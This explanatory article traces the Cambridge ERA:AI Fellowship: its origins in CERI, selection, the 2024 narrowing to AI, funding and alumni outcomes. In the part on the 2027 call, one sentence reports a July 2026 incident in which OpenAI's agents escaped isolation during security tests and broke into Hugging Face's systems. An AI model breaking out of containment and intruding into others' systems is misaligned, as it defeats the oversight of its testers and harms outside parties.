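# The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2024

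## What was the fellowship before 2024?

The Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2024 was a paid, eight-week summer research programme held in Cambridge, England, from 1 July to 23 August. ERA, the small non-profit that ran it, invited students and people early in their careers to work on a research project about AI safety or governance, each with an experienced mentor. It was the first edition to deal only with AI. In earlier summers, the programme had also taken people working on pandemics, nuclear war and climate change.

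All of those subjects concerned existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a collapse that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. The organisers called each subject a "cause area", a term from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good. ERA published most of its accounts of itself on the movement's online forum. It listed AI sometimes as one cause area and sometimes as two, because the work divides fairly naturally into technical AI safety and AI governance. Technical AI safety is research on the AI systems themselves, meant to make them behave as intended and to show when they do not. AI governance is research on the laws, institutions and company policies that direct how AI is built and used.

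### From CERI to ERA

Nandini Shiralkar, a student at Trinity College, founded the fellowship during the Covid-19 pandemic, according to Trinity College Cambridge's *Aspiring existential risk researchers complete summer fellowship programme* (2023). It was originally part of the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), which began in April 2021 as a project at the university. The EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruist projects, paid for ten fellows in the first summer. The fund's managers, including Daniel and Shlegeris, hoped the summer would let people catch up with the movement's thinking and test their fit for research.

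By 2022 the programme had more than doubled. CERI offered fellows ten weeks in Cambridge, a £5,600 stipend, a room in a college and weekly meetings with a mentor. It received about 650 applications for 24 places, and more than 60% of that year's fellows were undergraduates. They worked in five streams: AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear risk, extreme climate change, and a fifth for projects that did not fit neatly into the other four, as described in *Miscellaneous & Meta X-Risk Overview* (Aldred, 2022).

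The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at the university, mentored several of these fellows and described their projects in *CERI Fellows 2022*. Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney looked at companies that make DNA to order and asked whether the existing guidance on screening orders for dangerous sequences was technically feasible. Peter Rautenbach studied how flaws in machine learning could make false alarms more likely and harder to spot in the early-warning systems that inform decisions about nuclear weapons. His project belonged to two cause areas, which was not unusual.

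CERI told applicants that even an incredibly successful summer project would only slightly reduce the chance of catastrophe. In a note accompanying the recordings of that year's closing symposium, it emphasized training fellows for the careers they might go on to have, more than the work they finished by September.

On 13 December 2022, Nandini Shiralkar (2022) announced on the forum, in *Announcing ERA*, that the fellowship would leave CERI. CERI had grown into an umbrella for many projects, some run entirely by students, and would go back to being a student group. A new non-profit, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), would take over the fellowship and do little else. Shiralkar also wanted to move away from a name so similar to SERI, CHERI, BERI and LERI, because the organisers were spending time explaining which one they were.

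The organisation's new name left out "Cambridge". Chris Leong, a commenter, wanted to keep the word for its prestige, which he thought effective altruists tend to underrate. Shiralkar answered that the new name left ERA free to run a similar programme elsewhere, and that this outweighed the loss. The disagreement had little practical effect, because the programme kept "Cambridge" in its own name. It was called the ERA Cambridge Fellowship in 2023 and the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship in 2024, and it took place in Cambridge both times.

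### The 2023 edition

The summer 2023 fellowship was the first edition under ERA and the last with the full range of subjects. It ran from 3 July to 25 August, two weeks shorter than the year before. ERA paid fellows a salary equivalent to £31,200 a year, or £4,800 for the eight weeks. This was £600 a week, up from £560 in 2022. Housing, travel and meals during working hours were also covered. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, funded it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, was its fiscal sponsor, so ERA operated as a Rethink Priorities project and relied on its staff for much of the administration.

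Each cause area had a research manager on ERA's staff, who helped choose the area's fellows and then met each of them every week. ERA listed Moritz von Knebel for AI governance, Tilman Räuker for technical AI safety, Delaney for biosecurity, Irina Gueorguiev for nuclear security, Gideon Futerman for climate change and Joel Christoph for "miscellaneous and meta". Pálya, by then the community manager, looked after the biosecurity fellows who were in Cambridge. Delaney and Pálya had been fellows themselves the previous summer, when they worked on DNA screening.

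Each fellow proposed a topic, developed it into a plan with the research manager before the summer began, and was then matched with a mentor, an outside expert on the subject, for the project. Fellows had to submit an abstract by the end of the first week, including an explanation of how their project was meant to reduce risk. They presented their progress in week five, then handed in the finished work and spoke at a symposium in week eight. ERA also held 34 events with speakers, starting with a two-day introduction to the study of existential risk that fellows in any subject could follow.

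### ERA's theory of change

In 2023, ERA published a theory of change, a charity's written account of how its activities are supposed to produce the result it wants. ERA was unusually frank about which parts might fail. Under the plan, it would recruit promising people who were new to existential risk research and train them, mostly by having them carry out their own projects, with workshops alongside. It would also connect them to one another and to established researchers. Doing the work would let them find out whether they were good at this kind of research and wanted to continue. ERA expected some of them to then make a career in the field, giving it more and better researchers than it would otherwise have had.

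ERA picked out eight assumptions on which this depends and said how confident it was in each.

| Assumption | ERA's confidence | Grounds ERA gave |
|---|---|---|
| There is demand for such a fellowship | High | Talks with funders and other organisers; more than 600 applications |
| ERA has the resources to run it | High | Two earlier editions, past fundraising, an office and staff |
| Fellows are keen to learn | High | At least 81% named learning as a top priority in a survey before the summer |
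| The projects suit the fellows | Medium | ERA matches mentors with care, but mentors steer the projects more than ERA does |
| Hands-on work helps people judge a career | Medium | 2022 fellows rated testing their fit highly; studies from neighbouring fields |
| Networking leads to collaboration | High | 2022 fellows valued networking most; academic studies |
| Researchers and policymakers will engage with fellows | Medium | The range of speakers who agreed to come |
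| Fellows stay in the field afterwards | Low | Personal contact with alumni and some searching online |

Some of the "high" ratings have weaker support than they seem to. Six hundred applications show that many people would like a paid summer in Cambridge, but they provide little evidence about whether the field has jobs for those people afterwards, which is the kind of demand the theory depends on.

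The 2023 summer had mixed results in building fellows' knowledge, research skills and networks. In ERA's retrospective, Futerman and Shiralkar reported that fellows rated their gain in knowledge at 8.4 out of 10 on average and their gain in research skills at 7.1, and admitted that the attempt to teach research methods had gone rather badly. It is hard to design one methods workshop that suits both a mathematician and a treaty lawyer. Networking also fell short of the plan, though ERA had been confident about it. Most of the special events with outside researchers planned for the later weeks never happened, partly because August is a bad month for them and partly because fellows wanted the time for their projects. Fellows did make contacts through mentors, speakers and visits to other organisations, and many rated the other fellows as the most important part of the summer.

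The "low" at the end of the chain matters most, since the programme exists to increase the supply of researchers. ERA roughly estimated that 80% of its alumni were still doing relevant work, which included community building as well as research, and that 60% were doing research directly. Those figures are high for a "low" rating, but most of the alumni were still studying for degrees and had not yet had to choose a job. The first two cohorts also had only about 34 people, so 80% is about 27 people, and the percentage would change considerably if a few of them changed their minds. The measure also counts against the fellowship anyone who tries the field, finds that it does not suit them and leaves, even though ERA intended the fellowship to be used that way.

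Even a reliable figure of 80% would not show how much difference the programme made, because people who compete for a place on a fellowship about human extinction are presumably rather likely to work on the subject anyway. The nearest thing to evidence is six alumni profiles that ERA published after the summer of 2023. One of the alumni, Iyngkarran Kumar, who had modelled cyber attacks by advanced AI systems, thought it highly likely that he would not have had his next research job without the fellowship. Another, Charlie Harrison, who had studied whether protest could slow AI down, was unsure whether he would stay in the field. ERA warned that the six were not representative, and said it was conducting a separate evaluation that it might publish.

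ERA deliberately left one step out of its theory, the step from more and better research to a lower risk of catastrophe. It acknowledged that people dispute this step and pointed readers to the debate. The theory is therefore an account of how to produce researchers, and it includes no argument that their research makes the world safer.

### How ERA chose the 2023 fellows

ERA received 631 applications for the 2023 fellowship from 556 people, some of whom applied in more than one cause area. More than half of the applications arrived within three days of the deadline. Staff interviewed 80 applicants and accepted 31, about 5% of applications. Sixteen of the fellows were men and 13 were women, and 19 of the 31 came from the United States or the United Kingdom.

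Selection depended mostly on the written form, which asked about motivation, reasoning and experience, and then about the applicant's chosen subject. When Shiralkar announced ERA in December 2022, a commenter called Rina complained that hundreds of people had spent hours on the previous form for a couple of dozen places, and suggested a short first round. Shiralkar replied that a long form helped applicants to organise their thinking, and that several had said they learnt something from it. In 2023, ERA asked applicants to spend no more than two hours on the form. Seventeen of the successful applicants later reported spending an average of 6.8 hours, and one had spent 20. ERA called the two-hour guideline a mistake and considered splitting the form into two stages.

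ERA decided not to ask applicants what they would do with their summer if it turned them down, because it feared they would play down their other options to look needier. The worry is reasonable, but without the question ERA had no systematic way to favour people with no good alternative, which it recognised might increase its counterfactual impact.

Applicants who did well on the form had an interview of about half an hour with the research manager for their area, who asked everyone in that area the same questions. ERA then ranked the candidates within each area by a weighted average of their form and interview scores, weighted five to three. The interviews changed the rankings considerably, which ERA took as a reason to keep them.

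Dividing the places between areas was harder. AI governance drew 167 applications, technical AI safety 127, climate change 100, biosecurity 96, miscellaneous and meta 86, and nuclear security 51. (These add up to 627, four fewer than the total ERA gave.) The two AI areas accounted for about 47% of applications. ERA had planned for about 20 fellows, with three or four in each area regardless of how many people applied. Under that plan, a nuclear security applicant would have been roughly three times as likely to get a place as an AI governance applicant.

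The applications were better than expected, so ERA raised the number of places. It didn't have room to host everyone and let some fellows take part remotely. Trinity College Cambridge reported that all 31 came to Cambridge, but ERA wrote in its retrospective that it brought 24 researchers together, so perhaps seven worked from elsewhere. Staff could not take the 31 highest scores, because different people had marked different questions in each area and scores in biosecurity, for example, were not comparable with scores in climate change. Instead, they compared the general quality of the applications in each area and used their judgement to decide how many places each would get. A former research manager for climate change later counted five fellows in that area, which made its acceptance rate almost exactly the same as the overall rate.

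Because people could apply in several areas and selection was separate for each, some got in through a subject other than the one they wanted to make a career in. ERA noticed this side effect but did not know how to fix it.

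## Why did the 2024 fellowship cover only AI?

ERA explained the change in one sentence of a note at the foot of the post opening applications for 2024. It said it was concentrating on AI safety "to direct our resources and attention toward an increasingly capable emerging technology". It suggested that people who wanted to study other existential risks apply to a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago.

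Moritz von Knebel, who had been ERA's research manager for AI governance in 2023 and briefly its associate director, asked in the comments what had changed. He pointed out that AI had already been an increasingly capable emerging technology in 2023, when ERA still took fellows in every subject.

ERA said it focused on AI because Cambridge had exceptional AI researchers to draw on, ERA's alumni in AI had done well, and it saw a timely chance to influence how AI developed. It added that the other risks were no less important than before.

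Von Knebel found both main reasons weak, as did Gideon Futerman, a former fellow who had managed the climate change fellows in 2023 and who commented as GideonF. Neither opposed working on AI. Von Knebel worked at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, in 2023 and 2024, according to its staff profile *Moritz von Knebel*. Futerman's forum profile lists slowing AI down as part of his current work.

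### Was Cambridge especially suited to AI?

ERA had arranged to work with three groups at the university. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence studies how AI may affect society, the Krueger AI Safety Lab was a technical group in the engineering department, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) had some AI researchers. ERA's office, Meridian, also housed the Cambridge AI Safety Hub and several independent projects. ERA thought this was an ideal place to find mentors and research managers who knew about AI.

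Von Knebel replied that the local institutions were not new. As far as he knew, the fellowship had always been based at Meridian, so he wondered why ERA had only now noticed the advantage. He also thought the argument supported the opposite decision just as well, since having CSER nearby is a good reason to cover many risks.

Futerman thought that London might suit an AI programme better, because it probably has one of the world's highest concentrations of people working on AI governance. He saw Cambridge's advantage over other places as its habit of collaboration between people who study different risks. He recalled that most of the 2023 events were about subjects other than AI and that fellows from all the cause areas attended them.

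The 2023 programme largely supports his account. ERA's retrospective on that summer lists 32 talks and workshops, though it gives a total of 34 speaker events. Eight of the 32 were about AI, including one on AI and biosecurity. CSER researchers spoke at ten, only one of which was about AI, a talk by Matthijs Maas on the ethics and history of holding back a technology. The speakers at the other seven AI events came from elsewhere, including three from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. ERA listed no speakers from the Leverhulme Centre or the Krueger lab.

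This is weaker evidence about mentors, whom ERA mentioned specifically, and ERA may have formed some of its AI partnerships only for 2024. But the evidence suggests that before 2024 Cambridge contributed mostly its expertise in existential risk as a whole.

Futerman also said that many fellows had found it useful to be around people from other subjects. The retrospective supports this, though he co-wrote it with Shiralkar. They reported that fellows from different subjects often talked in the office and that almost every event drew a mixed audience. From the third week, ERA paid for dinner when fellows met to discuss research papers, and people joined groups outside their own subject. Futerman and Shiralkar were highly confident that the reading and discussion groups had encouraged fellows to learn about other subjects, but only weakly confident that holding events on every subject had made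 this learning more equal across subjects.

None of this shows how valuable the mixing was. Fellows valued one another highly, but they might have felt the same about a group who all worked on AI.

The retrospective also contains some support for narrowing the programme. Futerman and Shiralkar thought the events had taught fellows more about existential risk in general than about their own subjects. Fellows with narrow projects tended to get less from the events than those with broad ones. An organisation that wants to train AI researchers would have reason to worry about this, and it could spend more of the programme on AI if it covered no other subject.

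Narrowing the fellowship to AI would probably do less for research skills, in which fellows had rated their gains lower than in knowledge. The fellowship would still have to teach research methods to both mathematicians and people who study treaties, because AI governance includes international agreements.

### Had the AI fellows done better?

ERA called the success of its alumni the more important factor. It cited the six profiles it had published after the summer of 2023, four of which were about people who had gone on to further AI safety projects. ERA had meant the profiles to help applicants judge whether the programme would suit them, and had said at the time that they were not proof of its impact. These four people were also the only ones of the six who had worked on AI as fellows. The four-out-of-six figure therefore depends heavily on whom ERA chose to profile.

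The profiles don't show a clear advantage for AI either. Iyngkarran Kumar had an AI research job at the Transformative Futures Institute. Claire Dennis, who had studied the United Nations' possible role in governing AI, was looking for work with the UN and the US government while co-writing a paper. Catherine Brewer, who had studied how governments use AI for surveillance, had completed a summer fellowship at GovAI, a research organisation, and was about to start the last year of a degree at Oxford. Charlie Harrison was turning his fellowship research on protest into forum posts.

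Sarah Weiler, one of the two who had worked on other subjects, had compared ways to reduce the risk from nuclear weapons. She was now a data scientist at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, working on conflict risks and early warning. The other, Ximena, had looked at what existential risk researchers could learn from the study of disasters. She was finishing a master's degree and hoped to work on catastrophic climate risk. So one of the four AI fellows and one of the other two had a job related to the risk they had studied, but these numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

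Von Knebel doubted that even a full count would be a fair comparison. As he remembered it, the AI fellows were considerably more senior on average than the others, and some had several years of work experience. There were also more of them, so they would produce more success stories even if every fellow had the same chance. More jobs had opened in AI in the previous year than in nuclear security or climate change, although he noted that many more people were now competing for the AI jobs. He was proud of what his own fellows had done, and thought that helping some of them find work might have been the most useful thing he did at ERA.

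The six profiles don't show the difference in seniority that he described. Before the fellowship, Brewer had finished only the first year of an undergraduate degree and Kumar had just graduated, while Weiler was already studying for a master's. But ERA chose which fellows to profile, so these six are weak evidence about the average fellow.

Futerman added that the climate fellows had had little chance to build a track record. The fellowship had supported only seven, five of them in 2023. By his count, only three of those five had been free to take a job for more than three months since the fellowship ended. He thought they had achieved a lot in that time.

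He also said that 75% of the 2022 fellows in a cause area other than AI were by then working on existential risk from AI or had offers of PhD places to do so. He thought this was about as high as the rate among that year's AI fellows. He did not name the area or give the number of people, but the fellowship had 24 places across five streams that year, so 75% could easily be three people out of four.

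If the figure is typical, ERA did not need to recruit only AI fellows to produce AI researchers. But the figure also suggests that people who came to study something else found better opportunities in AI, which is close to ERA's own argument.

### Jobs and counterfactual impact

ERA had conceded that its alumni record showed little about fellows from other subjects. Its stronger argument was that AI safety was a young field, where someone early in their career could make a significant impact. ERA thought this was harder in well-established fields such as nuclear security and climate change.

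Futerman mostly accepted this. There were more junior jobs and internships in AI that were clearly related to existential risk. He was less sure that this increased the fellowship's counterfactual impact, the difference it makes compared with what its fellows would have done without it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of AI fellows go on to work in their field and 65% would have done so without the fellowship. Suppose also that 40% of climate fellows go on to work on catastrophic climate risk and 10% would have done so anyway. The fellowship would then have raised the climate fellows' chances by 30 percentage points and the AI fellows' by 15, even though the AI fellows' success rate is twice as high.

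Futerman thought many AI fellows might have found their jobs without ERA's help, and he knew of a few rejected applicants who had done something similar. Even when a fellow got a job because of ERA, the next candidate might have been only slightly worse, so the field might have gained very little. People in some of the other areas had backgrounds further from existential risk, so the fellowship could change their plans more, though he also expected the results there to vary more. On balance, he thought the supply of junior jobs favoured the switch to AI, but he was far from sure.

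The profiles contain one strong statement about the fellowship's effect on AI work and one about its effect on work outside AI. Kumar gave the fellowship much of the credit for his AI job. Weiler said that a joint nuclear risk project with CSER and ALLFED, which works on feeding people after a global catastrophe, would have had very little chance of happening if she had not been a fellow.

ERA could have gathered better evidence from people who narrowly missed a place. It could have asked the 49 people it interviewed and turned down in 2023 what they were doing a year later, and compared them with fellows in the same subject. In the discussion, ERA offered no such comparison and did not reply to either critic's objections. It also did not answer von Knebel's question about whether it would write a new theory of change for its new scope.

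### Did the funder want an AI fellowship?

Nobody in the discussion mentioned money, but the fellowship depended on Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The foundation had supported the programme since 2022, when it gave CERI $509,543, according to Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative*, which copies the foundation's own record. The 2022 and 2023 grants were for research on existential risks in general. In 2024, Open Philanthropy described the fellowship as one that "focuses on reducing risks from advanced AI".

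| Year | What the grant was for | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A summer programme on existential risk | $509,543 |
| 2023 | A fellowship on existential risk | £815,760, later £661,720 |
| 2024 | A summer fellowship on risks from advanced AI | £809,000, possibly reduced later |
| 2025 | Two fellowships on risks from advanced AI and a conference on technical AI governance | £1,876,458 |

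Some of these amounts are uncertain. Open Philanthropy first reported the 2023 grant as £815,760, then changed it to £661,720 in April 2025 without giving a reason.

For 2024, Open Philanthropy's page lists £809,000 as $832,814, or about $1.03 to the pound, far below the real exchange rate that year. *Existential Risk Alliance*, a record from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists the same £809,000 as $1,015,101, a realistic rate of about $1.25. Open Philanthropy probably reduced this grant too and updated only the dollar figure, so ERA may have received less than £809,000.

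The date of the 2024 grant is also unclear. Good Ventures gives January 2024, while Open Philanthropy later referred to it as "our April 2024 support". If January is right, ERA's funding was already for an AI programme well before fellowship applications closed on 5 April.

The grant shows that Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for a fellowship limited to AI, but not whose idea the limit was. ERA may have chosen AI and then asked for the money, or it may have learned what Open Philanthropy preferred to fund and planned accordingly. The foundation would probably have described the grant the same way in both cases.

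Some evidence suggests that Open Philanthropy had not ruled out broader programmes. It paid for ERA's fellowship from a budget for global catastrophic risks, which is not limited to AI. Longterm Wiki's *University of Chicago* also lists a $301,800 grant from Open Philanthropy in April 2024 to the Chicago fellowship that ERA had recommended to other applicants. That fellowship covered existential risks in general.

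A year later the Chicago programme was still open to other subjects, but its funding had moved towards AI. Open Philanthropy's 2025 grants were for student research in "AI and other existential risk areas", according to the foundation's description on Longterm Wiki. The foundation made them through a call for work on the risks of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. ERA may have expected this shift, but it gave no sign of that in its explanation.

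### Did the narrower scope last?

ERA still covered only AI in 2025, inviting applications in technical AI safety, AI governance and technical AI governance. The last of these is research that provides technical facts and tools for policy, such as risk assessment methods. ERA now described its mission as reducing the probability of catastrophic outcomes caused by AI, which it hoped to do by building a community of researchers. This was much the same approach as in the 2023 theory of change, applied to a single risk.

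ERA later returned to biosecurity in a separate programme. In September 2025, it advertised in *Join the Team* for research managers to run a fellowship on AI and biosecurity in January 2026. Suggested projects included testing whether advanced models could help someone make biological weapons, removing dangerous knowledge from models, and adding safeguards to biological design software.

ERA ran the new fellowship with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* gives the two organisations' somewhat wider aim, which included reducing extreme risks from both natural and engineered biological threats. They opened applications for another round in summer 2026, advertised in EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub*.

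ERA also started a Frontier AI Security Residency in Cambridge, which *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* listed with a deadline of 29 July 2026. Several of the residency's research managers work on ways to check, through computer hardware or inside data centres, whether AI developers are keeping to an agreement. ERA wrote in *Careers* that it had grown from one annual fellowship in 2025 to at least five programmes a year. By December 2026, it listed 16 research managers: seven for the main fellowship, six for the security residency and three for AI and biosecurity.

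The main fellowship still accepts only AI projects. In *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2027*, Reuben (2026) invited applications for a ten-week winter edition with the same three tracks as in 2025. She justified the programme by citing urgency and a shortage of researchers, and did not mention Cambridge's particular strengths. She argued that the next two or three years could be critical, and pointed to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their isolation during security tests and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

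Reuben also wrote that too little effort had gone into training people who can work on both technical and policy questions. So ERA still wants to mix disciplines, but only within AI. It has not brought back its climate change or nuclear security streams. Christina Krawec, one of its current AI governance research managers, specialises in nuclear non-proliferation and used to work at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

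## How was the 2024 fellowship run, and who took part?

### Terms and pay

ERA offered its 2024 fellows a salary at a rate of £34,125 a year, which came to £5,250 for the eight weeks from 1 July to 23 August (34,125 ÷ 52 × 8). The 2023 fellows received £4,800 for a programme of the same length.

ERA also provided housing, travel, help with visas, and meals during working hours. Fellows lived together at Emmanuel College, Cambridge, and had desks at ERA's office in the city centre. In special cases, ERA offered extra money to help fellows change careers.

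The fellowship now pays more but no longer provides housing. ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the pay for the winter 2027 edition as £10,000 for ten weeks, which ERA set with housing costs in mind. That is £1,000 a week, about £344 more than in 2024, or almost £1,500 more a month. Someone who rents a room in a shared house would probably have more money left after rent than a 2024 fellow did, before allowing for inflation. But fellows no longer live together as part of the programme, and many of the 2023 fellows rated the other fellows as the most important part of their summer.

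### Selection

Applicants for 2024 had until 5 April to answer short essay questions. ERA then interviewed those who did well and planned to give everyone a decision by May. It set aside April and May to help the new fellows develop their project ideas and to match them with mentors. To give applicants a starting point, it had suggested research on four kinds of risk, taken from a report by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. These were malicious use of AI, a race between developers, failures inside organisations, and AI systems that escape human control.

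ERA had listed several mistakes in its selection of the 2023 fellows, and it corrected some of them in 2024. People under 18 had applied in 2023, but ERA would have had legal difficulty hiring them, so it gave a minimum age in the 2024 announcement. It also said there that students and people early in their careers would probably benefit most.

In 2024, ERA again told people to expect the form to take about two hours, although it had called its two-hour guideline for 2023 a mistake. It may have shortened the form since 2023.

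ERA had also wanted to assign each question to a different person, who would mark every applicant's answer to it. This would have made the scores more consistent and kept a strong first answer from influencing the mark for the next one. But the method works only if the markers wait for the deadline, and in 2024 ERA reviewed applications as they came in. It urged people to apply early because it would make offers as soon as it found suitable candidates. An early offer leaves more time to arrange a visa, but rolling review can put late applicants at a disadvantage, and most people had applied late in 2023.

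ERA does not appear to have published the number of applications for 2024, so the acceptance rate is unknown. The two AI areas received 294 applications in 2023. If the 2024 programme received the same number for its 28 places, its acceptance rate was about 10%, roughly twice the overall rate in 2023. The true rate could easily be lower, because more people were trying to enter the field by 2024.

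Selection has since become more elaborate. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, about the top 20% of applicants for winter 2027 would get a first interview. The most promising would then get a second, shorter interview, and ERA would contact their referees.

### Staff

In early 2024, ERA advertised for an operations manager and several research managers, some for technical AI safety and some for governance. The jobs could be part-time or full-time, in Cambridge or remote, and ERA wanted people to start in March if possible. It expected to host about 30 fellows.

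By December 2024, four months after the fellowship ended, ERA listed nine staff. Founder Nandini Shiralkar was still among them, along with associate director Robert Harling, programme manager Olivia Benoit, operations manager Stephen Robcraft and five research managers.

| Research manager | Field | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Richard Moulange | Technical governance | PhD candidate in biomedical machine learning at Cambridge; fellow in AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank |
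| Morgan Simpson | AI governance | Former research fellow at GovAI; writing two white papers for an AI governance group at Oxford |
| Yulu Niki Pi | AI governance | PhD researcher at Warwick; worked on EU AI regulation for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence |
| Rudolf Laine | Technical AI safety | Computer science graduate of Cambridge; had recently run a project on testing language models |
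| Fazl Barez | Technical AI safety | Research fellow at Oxford working on safety and on how models function internally; affiliated with the Krueger AI Safety Lab and CSER |

None of the six research managers from 2023 was on the 2024 list. Several of the new ones held research posts or were studying for doctorates elsewhere, which fits ERA's offer of part-time work.

Moulange was the only manager for the eleven fellows in technical governance (ERA's name at the time for technical AI governance). The other two tracks each had two managers for eight or nine fellows. The managers seem to have shared work across tracks, though, because Pi, whose title was in AI governance, wrote a paper with a technical governance fellow.

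### Research managers and mentors

ERA said little in 2024 about how a research manager's job differed from a mentor's. Its job advert mentioned only "support and guidance" for fellows, and its programme description said fellows would work closely with a mentor on their research.

The current ERA FAQ gives a fuller account of how fellows are supported, but it may not match what happened in 2024. A research manager keeps the project on track and comments on the research itself where they know the subject. The mentor talks to the fellow for an hour each week, gives feedback, suggests reading and introduces possible collaborators. ERA considers the mentor the best person to advise on where and when to publish. Fellows can suggest mentors, but the research manager makes the final match.

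The two roles can overlap. According to a later ERA job advert, *AI Research Managers*, a manager's duties included advising fellows on research methods and publication, and a manager could also become a fellow's mentor.

Papers from the 2024 fellowship suggest that some managers were already closely involved in the research. Moulange and Pi co-authored papers with fellows, including *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024). Arturs Kanepajs was a technical governance fellow and Vladimir Ivanov was a technical AI safety fellow, so that paper also spanned two of the programme's tracks. All its authors were ERA fellows or staff, and it did not list a mentor.

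No list of the 2024 mentors appears to have survived, but one paper names two people who did that kind of work. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange et al., 2024) credits Jamie Bernardi and Merlin Stein, who was at the University of Oxford, with equal shares of the supervision and with "external support". The paper does not call them mentors, but outside experts supervising a fellow's project fit ERA's description of a mentor.

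*Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (Huang, Pi and Mougan, 2024) acknowledges the fellowship but does not describe anyone's role in it. Allison Huang was the fellow and Pi the research manager. Mougan worked at the European Commission's AI Office and could have been Huang's mentor or only a collaborator.

### The fellows

An archived page, ERA's *Our Fellows*, lists 28 people, with eight in technical AI safety, 11 in technical governance and nine in AI governance. Their short biographies show that 18 were students, counting Kaivu Hariharan, who was between a first degree and a master's at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three of the 18 were doing doctorates, and five, including Hariharan, were doing master's degrees or about to start one. The other ten appear to have been undergraduates, although some of the biographies do not give the level of study. Those ten made up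 a little over a third of the cohort, compared with more than 60% for undergraduates in 2022.

Seven of the eight fellows in technical AI safety were students, compared with four of the nine in AI governance. Most of the ten fellows who were not students had a recent degree or some experience in policy research. Einar Urdshals, for example, had just completed a doctorate in theoretical physics. Few had worked for long outside research. The main exception was Kanepajs, who had spent more than ten years in finance. Severin Field had also worked outside research, as an engineer at Intel.

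Six fellows had studied at the University of Cambridge or were still there, including Edward Kembery, who had helped set up the policy wing of the Cambridge AI Safety Hub.

Three of the eight technical fellows, Karim Abdel Sadek, Itamar Pres and Joschka Braun, were also interns at the Krueger AI Safety Lab. Together with Barez's affiliation, this is better evidence for ERA's claim about Cambridge's strength in AI than anything in the 2023 programme, whose listed speakers included no one from the lab. ERA had named the lab as a partner for 2024, and the partnership evidently involved real people and projects. It is unclear whether the three got their internships through the fellowship or the lab chose them independently. If the lab had already taken them on, they would probably have spent the summer on AI safety research anyway.

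The same doubt applies to many of the others. ERA's 2023 theory of change focused on recruiting promising people new to existential risk research, but in 2024 at least a dozen of the 28 already had some tie to AI safety or effective altruism. Hariharan and Misha Gerovitch helped lead an AI safety group at MIT, and Carson Ezell led policy research for a similar group at Harvard. Alejandro Ortega had run the effective altruism group in Oxford, and Urdshals had taken part in AI Safety Camp, another research programme.

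ERA's recruitment may have contributed to this. In its 2024 announcement, ERA asked readers to recommend the programme to people they knew, because a personal recommendation makes someone much more likely to apply. In 2023, applicants had most often heard about the fellowship through personal connections and effective altruist sources. Recruiting through these networks is cheap and finds people who care about the subject, but many of them will already be planning a career in it.

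Ezell had already been a fellow in 2022, so he was hardly new to the field, though a second summer might still have been useful to him.

Other fellows were changing direction. Rosco Hunter, a doctoral student at Warwick, was moving into AI governance during the fellowship, and Kanepajs had begun working in the field only in mid-2023. The fellowship had more opportunity to change the plans of fellows like them.

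### Where the fellows went

ERA's *Alumni outcomes* lists 27 former fellows who work on reducing risks from advanced AI, out of more than 200 people ERA has supported across all its programmes. Nine of the 27 were in the 2024 cohort.

| Fellow | In ERA's description of the 2024 cohort | On ERA's later alumni list |
|---|---|---|
| Jai Patel | Working with the UK AI Security Institute's safeguards team | UK AI Security Institute |
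| Alejandro Ortega | About to begin six months at Apollo Research | Apollo Research |
| Carson Ezell | Undergraduate at Harvard | Harvard University |
| Tom Reed | Researcher in technical governance | UK AI Security Institute |
| Edward Kembery | Master's graduate in AI and ethics | GovAI |
| Einar Urdshals | New PhD in theoretical physics | Timaeus |
| Pauline Kuss | Doctoral student in Berlin | Institute for Law & AI |
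| Duncan McClements | Economics student at Cambridge | *Inference Magazine* |
| Jack Miller | Undergraduate in Australia | Entrepreneur First |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was called the AI Safety Institute in 2024. Apollo Research, where Ortega went, tests whether models deceive their users.

The fellowship does not deserve credit for all nine. When ERA wrote their biographies, Patel was already working with the institute and Ortega already had his placement at Apollo. Unless ERA updated those biographies late in the summer or afterwards, the fellowship probably had little to do with either job. Ezell was a Harvard student before the fellowship, so his entry shows no change.

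The remaining six moved somewhere new. Of these, Urdshals is perhaps the strongest sign that the fellowship influenced where people went. His earlier AI safety research had been on other topics, but as a fellow he applied singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, to small AI models. He then joined Timaeus, a research organisation that specialises in that theory. The fellowship could have led him there, but he might also have chosen the project because he already wanted to work in that area.

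ERA chose whom to list, so nine out of 28 is not a success rate. The actual rate could be higher or lower. Hunter, Kanepajs and Nathalie Maria Kirch, who was about to start a doctorate at King's College London, are not on the list, but any of them may still be working on AI safety. The list is also out of date in at least one place. ERA lists Claire Dennis, a 2023 fellow, at GovAI, but says in her profile on the same page that she now works at Microsoft.

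ERA also publishes 12 unsigned testimonials, five of them labelled 2024. Those five are warm, but mostly about the experience itself. One fellow got better at finding research questions worth asking, another could test their fit for a new area, and a third enjoyed being among ambitious people. Only one of the five fellows mentions career opportunities, and none says they would have ended up doing something else without the fellowship. Iyngkarran Kumar said almost exactly that about his job after the 2023 edition.

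A sixth testimonial, about the generosity of senior researchers, is labelled "2022 + 2024". It cannot be about the 2024 summer, because ERA had published a slightly longer version before that summer began, under the name "Carson E." and the year 2022. In a separate testimonial, signed as a 2024 fellow, Ezell praised the freedom to explore his own ideas with plenty of support and little bureaucracy, and doubted that a similar opportunity existed elsewhere.

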